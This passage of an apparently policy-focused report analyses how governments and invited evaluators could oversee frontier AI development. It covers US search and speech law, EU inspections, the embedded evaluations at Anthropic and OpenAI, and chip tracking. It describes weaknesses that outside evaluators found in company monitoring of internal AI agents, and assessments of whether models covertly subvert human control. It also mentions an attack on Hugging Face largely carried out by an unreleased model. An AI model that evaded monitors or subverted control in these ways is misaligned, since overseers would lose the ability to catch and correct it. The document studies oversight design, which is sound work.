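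In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducted a search when it acquired a man's phone location records. Those records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, or about 100 a day, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The tracker on a lobster boat sends 600 points during ten hours at sea, so Maine would have as many points after 22 such days. In June 2026 the Court ruled that a demand for the location data of smartphone users in an area is also a search, as Quinlan (2026) reports in *High Court Remands Geofencing Cases In Wake Of New Rules*.

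Thompson's supporters argue that *Burger* does not cover this kind of monitoring. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief by a conservative think tank, contends that *Burger* allows inspections, which begin and end, but not surveillance. It objects that the device reports even when the owner is using the boat for pleasure. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy the scheme "with no judicial oversight and no endpoint".

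*Thompson* is also weaker authority than it looks, because both sides made concessions in the trial court. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Maine accepted that tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated. An AI developer would dispute that its own industry is closely regulated.

Still, continuous access has one advantage under the third condition. An inspector who can visit at any time can single out a company, but if every covered developer sends a feed, no official decides whom to watch or when. If the feed carried a fixed list of measurements, such as the loss and the number of security alerts, it would resemble the lobster tracker, which transmits only a position. The Supreme Court has also long accepted routine reporting duties. In 1974 it upheld a law that required banks to report large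 cash transactions to the government.

Transcripts and staff messages are different, because officials with access to a million transcripts have to choose which to open, and they could choose out of a safety concern or a grudge. They would also have access to the work of people who have nothing to do with the danger. *Burger* helps the agency a little, because the Court said that a statute need not fix the number of inspections if it limits officials' discretion in other ways. The one-sentence law has no such limits, so it would probably fail even if a court accepted that AI was a closely regulated industry.

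The feed that is easiest to defend in court is also the least useful for finding unknown risks. An open-ended search is more useful but much harder to defend. Congress cannot list the records that would reveal a danger nobody has imagined, but it can specify which records officials may open first and what they must do before opening more.

### What the law would have to contain

A careful legislature would write the statute as if frontier AI were not closely regulated. The agency would lose little, since it could still look without suspicion. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court said that an agency could investigate "just because it wants assurance" that a company was obeying the law. It does have to keep its demand reasonably specific and relevant to a lawful inquiry. A statute with a good chance of surviving would contain at least these provisions:

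- **Purpose.** Officials look for dangers of serious physical or economic harm from frontier models, and for nothing else.
- **Basic feed.** Every covered developer sends the same listed measurements at the same intervals.
- **Steps.** Officials may read a sample of transcripts chosen by a published method, and any that an automated monitor flags. To open employees' messages they must record a specific reason.
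- **Objection.** The developer can take any demand beyond the basic feed to a judge before it owes a penalty.
- **Preservation.** While the judge decides, the developer must keep the disputed records unchanged.
- **Urgency.** Officials can seek a warrant without notice if they expect someone to destroy records, and can act at once in a real emergency.

The steps address an objection that businesses have raised in other industries. In its brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that an administrative search is reasonable only if it is connected to the government's interest. An employee's message about a strange training result would be connected to that interest, but a message about a sick child would not.

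If a judge took a week to rule on an objection, the agency would miss about 12% of a two-month run, and an appeal could easily outlast the run. The duty to preserve records protects the evidence but does not stop the model from becoming more dangerous in the meantime, so the law would need a separate emergency power to pause training. The Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson*, another brief for the lobstermen, argues that owners have a right to precompliance review even in closely regulated industries. If the Supreme Court agreed, a statute without such review would fail whether or not AI training counts as a closely regulated industry.

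Employees may have rights of their own. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed a union official to object when state officers took papers from an office he shared with colleagues. An engineer might argue the same about messages on a company system, although many employers warn staff that the company can read them. Training records and logs from internal use can also include information about outsiders. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, saw this problem arise as companies such as Uber and Airbnb entered regulated markets, and warned that more data on individuals than ever was passing to the government "under the guise of regulatory oversight". A developer has little reason to defend a customer's privacy at its own expense, so the statute should keep customer data out of the feed unless officials need it.

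### When inspectors find a crime

Prosecutors charged Joseph Burger with five counts of possessing stolen property and one of running his business without registration. His lawyers argued that the inspection law was a way to catch criminals without warrants. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an otherwise proper inspection does not become illegal just because the inspector discovers a crime or is a police officer with the power to arrest.

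The legal limits on a search depend partly on its purpose. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court held that firefighters could stay in a burnt building to find the cause of a fire, but investigators who came back later to gather evidence for an arson case needed an ordinary warrant. In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), it struck down a public hospital's policy of testing pregnant patients for cocaine in cooperation with the police, because the immediate aim was to gather evidence for law enforcement. In 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a federal judge in Texas similarly refused to let officials conduct a workplace immigration raid with an administrative warrant, which has a weaker standard, in place of a criminal one.

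Under these cases, a safety agency that came across evidence of fraud in a training log could normally pass it to prosecutors, but prosecutors could not send the agency in to look for it. This limit would be hard to enforce if the agency's staff were permanently on site, because a prosecutor's hint could influence what they read next. A record of every request the staff made, with the reason for it, would help a court work out later whether the request came before the hint.

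Companies cannot refuse to produce records on the ground that the records incriminate them, but individuals can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. If engineers know that monitors may lawfully forward their messages to prosecutors, some will stop answering questions and others will stop writing things down. Evaluators would then lose the candid discussion that makes access to staff useful.

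American aviation has a partial solution in a voluntary programme. Airlines that join analyse routine flight data for hazards and share it with the Federal Aviation Administration, which promises not to use the data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A similar rule for AI could bar the use of monitoring data to penalise honest mistakes but allow its use against people who falsified logs or knowingly hid a danger. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a developer could then protect itself by putting evidence of a crime into the feed.

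### Forcing a company to speak

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in a lawyer's advertising if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics advertise state services, including abortion.

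The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is now considering how these rules apply to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company claimed the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation, among other objections. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* says he accepted that the information could help users decide whether to trust a model.

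Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to a list of ingredients. xAI replied in the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. The appeal judges seemed unpersuaded by the company at a hearing on 18 November, where they cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

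The case matters for monitoring because xAI's arguments would work against other transparency laws too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers it worth following for this reason, although the law itself is modest. In April 2026 xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

A requirement to hand existing logs to an agency is easier to defend legally than a requirement to write risk assessments, because handing over logs does not make the developer express a view. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make websites assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even in confidential reports to the state. The judges objected that the law compelled companies to give opinions on controversial questions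 about speech. A developer might raise the same objection to a duty to estimate the chance of its model causing a disaster. The state could answer that it is asking about a product's physical dangers, not about which lawful speech people should see. That is a good answer when the risk is hacking or weapons, but it is weaker when the risk is persuasion.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to judge competitors' products.

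The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the statute warned companies how the agency might use their data, so a company that then submitted data in exchange for the right to sell pesticides had no claim. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

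A monitoring statute should state from the start who may see a developer's secrets. An official who reads about a training method and tells nobody leaves its commercial value intact, so reading alone is unlikely to be a taking, which would require compensation. Passing the method to a rival or publishing it would be much more serious, and if the method gave its owner a lead worth $5bn, taxpayers might owe a similar amount.

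Developers could try to distinguish *Monsanto* because nobody needs a federal permit to train a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a government benefit that farmers had to earn by giving up part of their crop. It distinguished raisins from the hazardous pesticides in *Monsanto*. Frontier models look more like pesticides, but a court that doubted they were dangerous might treat them like raisins.

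The trial judge, Bernal, found xAI unlikely to win its takings claim "based on the Complaint as pled", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but said xAI had not shown what was special about its own. The law firm Jones Walker notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. It sees a better argument in the law's coverage of systems released before the law existed, because their developers had no warning. A law that required monitoring only of future training runs would avoid that problem.

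Stationing inspectors permanently in an office might also count as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. Stationing resident inspectors is therefore probably not a taking if they do inspection work, and a data feed avoids the issue because nobody enters the building.

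### Business premises in Europe

The main European cases come from competition law, under which the European Commission makes surprise visits to companies it suspects of fixing prices or abusing their market power. These visits start from suspicion, but the cases also set limits on what officials may do inside a business.

In 1987 the chemical company Hoechst refused to let European Commission officials search its offices. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises. But it still required a legal basis for any intrusion, protection against arbitrary or disproportionate measures, and a clear statement of what the officials were looking for.

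The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, gave companies more protection in *Société Colas Est v France* (2002). French inspectors had raided 56 companies without a judge's permission on a single day in 1985 and taken several thousand documents. The court held that a company's offices could count as its home and that French law had too few safeguards against abuse. Later in 2002 the Court of Justice took this ruling into account in *Roquette Frères*. If the Commission wants national police to help it enter a building, a national judge may have to approve. The judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and can ask for an explanation of the Commission's suspicion, but cannot demand its file or decide whether the inspection is needed.

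The most useful case for AI is *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015). The Commission ordered an inspection of the railway company over one suspected abuse, but before the inspection it told its inspectors about a second suspicion that the order did not mention. They found documents on the second matter, which the Commission used to order further inspections. The Court annulled the later orders. Officials who find something by chance may open a new inquiry into it, but they may not use an existing order to search for something it does not cover. The Court accepted, however, that the Commission does not need a judge's approval in advance, because EU courts can review an inspection afterwards.

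Someone searching for unknown risks could say that every discovery is a chance discovery. A purpose as wide as "any danger" would leave a developer with little of the protection in *Deutsche Bahn*, but a list of named dangers would exclude the unknown risks that the search is meant to find. The EU AI Act's test of systemic risk falls between the two. It is broad enough to include unexpected model capabilities, but it does not justify looking for evidence of price-fixing.

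The Act also sets procedural limits. Under Article 92, the Commission must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access to a model. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data once they no longer need it. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights from EU product law, including a chance to be heard before a decision, normally with at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

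These rules suit a series of specific requests. A permanent feed would be hard to justify under them, because the Commission would have to show that it strictly needed each kind of data before it knew what the data contained. If the EU wanted continuous monitoring, it would be safer to pass a law for it, with safeguards like those the European Court of Human Rights required for mass interception of communications in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021).

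### The gap for private evaluators

Hardly any of this applies to an evaluator whom a developer invites in. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, the Fourth Amendment constrains only the government. Even when the government searches, a company that consents gives up its objection. So METR can read a million transcripts at OpenAI without a warrant, a statute or a stated suspicion, as long as its contract allows this. This helps explain why voluntary evaluators reached training runs in 2026 before any American agency did.

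Private monitoring loses its exemption from the Fourth Amendment if the government takes control of it. *Security Monitoring of the Cyber Space* (2016), a technical survey, observes that the Amendment may apply to monitoring that a government agency directs. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug tests that private railways gave their staff. Federal rules required some of the tests and permitted others. The Court held that even the permitted tests counted as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and claimed a right to the results.

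The private assessors in the FRONTIER Act would probably count as government searchers too, since the state would license them, receive their reports and fine developers that denied them access. The White House Accord, by contrast, encourages monitoring but does not require it, and the results go to the company's own board. An evaluator working under the accord is probably still a private party, though that could change if an official started to direct the work.

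When monitoring stays private, developers can protect themselves by contract, but the engineers whose messages an evaluator reads did not negotiate the terms and have no constitutional claim against a private evaluator such as METR. No judge decides whether a request went too far, so the next developer and evaluator have no public rulings to guide them.

The evaluator also has no right to demand access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, finds that auditors typically have limited access to the systems they examine, and minimal access if they work without the company's cooperation. If the developer refuses a request, the evaluator can complain or leave, whereas an agency with a valid subpoena can ask a court to enforce it.

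Private evaluators' access may also make it easier for the state to obtain a developer's records than the Constitution was meant to allow. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over records that the bank held. *Carpenter* narrowed this rule for location data but did not abolish it. Prosecutors might therefore subpoena an evaluator for a developer's transcripts, leaving the developer with a weaker objection than if they had demanded the transcripts from the developer directly. Contracts should at least require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, so that the developer can go to court before the evaluator complies.

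## Outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whom a developer invites to work inside the company, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluator's contract has to set most of the terms that a statute and a judge would set for a government inspector.

The company and the evaluators usually begin by negotiating what the evaluators will examine and what they may publish. The company then vets the evaluators and gives them laptops and a contact for their requests. The evaluators test systems, question staff, read records and write a private report. The company checks the report for mistakes and asks the evaluators to remove secrets, and the evaluators then publish a version of what remains.

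In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, set out the main choices about outside evaluators. They ask what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, when they come, how long they stay, what terms they work under and what they publish. They also ask whom evaluators can turn to if the company ignores a serious finding.

### What evaluators examine

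A narrow assessment costs less than a broad one, and the company can predict which secrets the evaluators will see. But evaluators who are allowed to examine only one system are unlikely to discover a danger in another. A broader assessment is better for finding unknown risks, though it needs more expertise and exposes more of the company's work.

Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least three subjects: whether the company's monitors catch misbehaviour by the AI agents it uses internally, whether its security controls confine those agents, and whether models develop harmful tendencies in training. Later assessments could examine how well the company protects its model weights or whether it keeps to any future agreement to slow development.

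No contract can list every record that will turn out to matter. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have the company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. This default is particularly important for unknown risks, because evaluators who have to justify each request will struggle to explain why they need evidence of something nobody has identified.

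Direct access to systems lets evaluators test a safeguard instead of accepting the company's description of it. They might have an agent do something suspicious and see whether an alert reaches a person. Such tests can cause false alarms or interrupt real work. The company can label the evaluators' activity so that staff can ignore the alerts, but then the test no longer shows how staff would respond to a real alert.

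Staff often know things nobody has written down, such as which alerts their team has learned to ignore. But in interviews, some may reveal trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, while others may become more guarded or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators cannot see. Internal messages would reveal even more, but they mix talk about safety with business plans and private matters.

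Documents are easier for the company to control. Incident logs and earlier test results can show evaluators where to look, but someone at the company has to find and redact them, and may pick the flattering ones. Documents written for or by outsiders can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Most assessments will need all of these sources so that evaluators can check an engineer's account against the logs and the system itself.

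### How long they stay and when they come

A visit of fixed length is the easiest to plan, so companies are more likely to agree to it. But nobody knows how long the work will take until the evaluators understand the systems, and a deadline discourages them from following up a surprise in the last few days. If the visit instead lasts until they have answered a set of agreed questions, they have time to investigate surprises, but the cost is uncertain and the two sides may disagree about when the evaluators have done enough.

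Evaluators with a permanent place in the company can follow a training run from start to finish and check whether fixes last. This takes more staff on both sides. People who share an office for years may also become reluctant to criticise one another, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the findings.

Temporary visits can easily miss a short-lived problem. Suppose evaluators spend three weeks at a company every quarter, and something goes wrong in training for two weeks. The evaluators will be there for at least part of it only if it begins during their visit or in the two weeks before, which is five weeks out of thirteen, or 38% of the time. If the company has kept its rollouts and checkpoints, they may still find the problem on their next visit, but the run may be over by then.

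A regular schedule also gives the company time to put things in order before evaluators arrive. Unannounced visits avoid this, but vetting, supervision and interviews are hard to arrange at a day's notice. A serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities can also trigger a visit. This sends scarce evaluators where they are most needed, as long as the company recognises and reports the event. If the company decides when every visit happens, it can invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results.

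### Protecting secrets without weakening the assessment

Working on site is safer in one respect than working remotely. A remote evaluator needs login details that work over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might steal a model's weights or tamper with its safeguards. On site, evaluators can use the company's own computers, and nothing has to leave the building. But they also learn more by accident, from overheard conversations and other people's screens. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to their rivals.

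The company can log what evaluators open, limit what they take away and bar them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. In the United States, a statute imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that under strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. Barring evaluators from joining a competitor could be difficult in California, which generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from taking a lawful job, so the restriction might need a statute there too.

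Security measures can also make an assessment worse. An escort protects secrets but may hear every question, which could make staff less frank. If the company holds the evaluators' notes, it can find out what they suspect. A company may need to use both measures in its most sensitive areas, but evaluators should be able to object and to tell readers how the restrictions affected their work.

Evaluators need legal protection too, because they may test less thoroughly or soften their conclusions if they fear a lawsuit. In the contract, the company can promise not to sue them for honest testing within the agreed scope. The contract can also preserve any right they have to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

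### What the public can read

The company risks least if the public never learns that an assessment took place, but then it faces no outside pressure to act on the findings. Announcing only that evaluators have visited is little better, because readers may take the visit as reassurance. A summary of the findings is more useful, though readers cannot judge whether the evidence supports it. A detailed report lets them check the evidence and helps other developers find similar faults, but it takes longer to prepare and may reveal weaknesses to attackers.

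Amodei has proposed that a developer could redact information from evaluators' reports if it is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This rule is sensible, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal. For example, if evaluators found that a new training method made models more deceptive, competitors as well as the public would be interested. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions.

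Some companies may want an exit clause that lets them block publication after reading the findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would then see mostly favourable reports and could not tell how many unfavourable ones companies had blocked.

### The first engagements

METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Its single evaluator found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. The pilot was a single visit, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

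METR went to OpenAI with Redwood Research in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that the team had three members and at first only two days on site. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that the team could clear up questions and address gaps in earlier drafts. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts, and they requested a more complete set. They estimated that the records were still missing about 10% of the agents' activity. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing together.

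Both engagements were small. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic, or about 15 working days, and three people spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 person-days. The contract for the OpenAI inquiry let the company redact almost any non-public information, but the investigators could tell readers how much the redactions mattered.

In October METR and Redwood described another exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and appears to have been separate from the inquiry into the attack. Each organisation sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

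According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The public therefore learned less about this review than about the inquiry into the attack.

In both tests of monitoring, one or two outsiders found faults the developer had missed, and did so within about three weeks. That is good evidence that such testing is worth doing, at least while the systems are this new. It is weaker evidence about oversight of training, because none of these evaluators followed a training run in progress.

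### The promises of September

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes his demand for "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted the evaluators to check that companies were keeping their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models were aligned.

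Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. He promised evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

"Employee-like access" is imprecise because employees differ in what they can see. Payroll staff never see a training run, and a researcher on one project may know little about another. Charnock and colleagues therefore compare evaluators with employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. Employees normally have to keep what they see confidential, so the phrase also leaves unclear what evaluators may publish.

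Anthropic began carrying out its promise fairly quickly. As CNA has reported, METR employees have been working at the company since October. But the first evaluator Anthropic announced was a business partner.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would do the job. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

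That is $200m a year from each. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and support, $200m would pay for 500 of them. Some of the money will surely go on other things, but the rest could still pay for far more than the six people METR had at Anthropic.

Accenture already had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a business group built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a damning report on the model's safety could cost it sales. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic,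 but Accenture would still have reason to avoid findings that put businesses off AI altogether.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard for outside assessments, has set minimum conditions for independence. Drawing on these, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should have editorial control over their reports and disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should also avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on commercial ties. Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict, but it does not remove Accenture's reason to be lenient.

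Anthropic could reply that few organisations have enough people for the work and that Accenture won't be the only evaluator. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but eventually wants the money to come from the state or a pooled fund.

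Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but American audit firms must tell their clients in writing each year about relationships that might affect their independence. A pooled fund would go further than disclosure, because a harsh report would no longer put the next fee at risk. Someone would still have to decide which evaluators received the money, and the companies that paid into the fund would want a say. Nonprofits that pay their own costs avoid this problem, but they may not be able to afford a permanent team at every developer.

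Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest as well. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. That is a reasonable minimum, but in such a small field many evaluators will have friends at the companies they assess, or hope to work there.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's September promise.

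Apollo is to have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

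In the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. This is close to what Apollo Research asked for when it argued for outside assessments of training runs. But OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. If all six people work full time, they will put in about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 that investigators spent on site after the Hugging Face attack.

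METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, which suits a search for unknown risks. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. According to Mother Jones, METR ideally wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

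Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, were due to start in early December and stay for six weeks. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

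Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI therefore knows that the public will learn of each refusal, although Transluce will still lack the missing evidence.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. This is the closest of the four projects to continuous monitoring of training, but thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Such a refusal would show some independence, although Goodfire might still welcome another offer.

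### Interviews and publication

OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to raise a concern therefore has to accept that the company will know. This is a serious weakness, since the people with the most worrying information may be the least willing to be seen passing it on.

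Apollo also cannot publish a claim based only on what an employee says. If an engineer says that her team ignored an alert, Apollo may report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But interviews are most valuable for learning things nobody wrote down, which are also the hardest to verify independently. In those cases, readers may learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something without learning what it was.

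Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and another on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public if it found a danger in an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

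### How the pilots compare with employee-like access

| Term | Employee-like access, as proposed by Amodei or Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety commitments, incidents and alignment | A separate, agreed subject for each evaluator |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems and records | Permissions like those of internal risk staff | Selected models, data and records |
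| Further requests | Granted unless the company has a specific reason to refuse | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests and can withhold material from Apollo |
| Conversations | Relevant staff, meetings and internal messages | Approved staff for Apollo and Transluce; no Slack for any evaluator |
| Redaction | Sensitive information, but not unfavourable findings as such | The same principle for Apollo; non-public information generally for Transluce |
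| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports by Apollo, with limits on what staff said; one by Transluce, without results on internal-only models |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme's four evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks those conversations help evaluators find their blind spots.

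Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that in the week he left, outside assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. He said he asked his colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, and that nobody had a good answer.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of it and can give each evaluator different terms. This is a fair criticism, though it would apply to almost any voluntary assessment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the projects a reasonable first step towards something broader.

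OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use an existing process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Another OpenAI employee, Lama Ahmad, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

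The claim about standards is largely correct. Anthropic had said in September that none existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. But the pilots can be compared with what Altman had promised without an industry standard, and by November guidance was available from the AI Evaluator Forum, Charnock and colleagues, and METR. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with short pilots and revise the terms afterwards, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators off Slack, since OpenAI could have given them access only to its safety teams' channels.

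OpenAI has partly backed its promise to deepen the work with a plan for a second assessment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry it out over about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions. They have not settled the details.

A larger gap is that none of the four projects is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. For example, someone on site could compare the times of alerts with the times runs stopped, to check whether staff follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a run after an alert. METR might be able to do this for the one run it is studying, but it has agreed to study how the model behaves, not how OpenAI's staff respond.

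## Tracking chips, data centres and cloud customers

An embedded evaluator can examine only what the developer shows it, so it may never learn of a training run that the developer does not mention. A developer that invites no evaluators avoids this scrutiny entirely. But a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which developers usually buy or rent from other companies. A government can therefore look for training runs without the developer's help by tracking chips, questioning the companies that rent them out and measuring data centres' power use.

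One reason to track chips, data centres and cloud customers is to check that developers have declared every training run above a legal compute threshold. States that agreed to restrict training would also want to check on one another. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on cameras, features built into chips and visiting inspectors.

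### How many chips a large run needs

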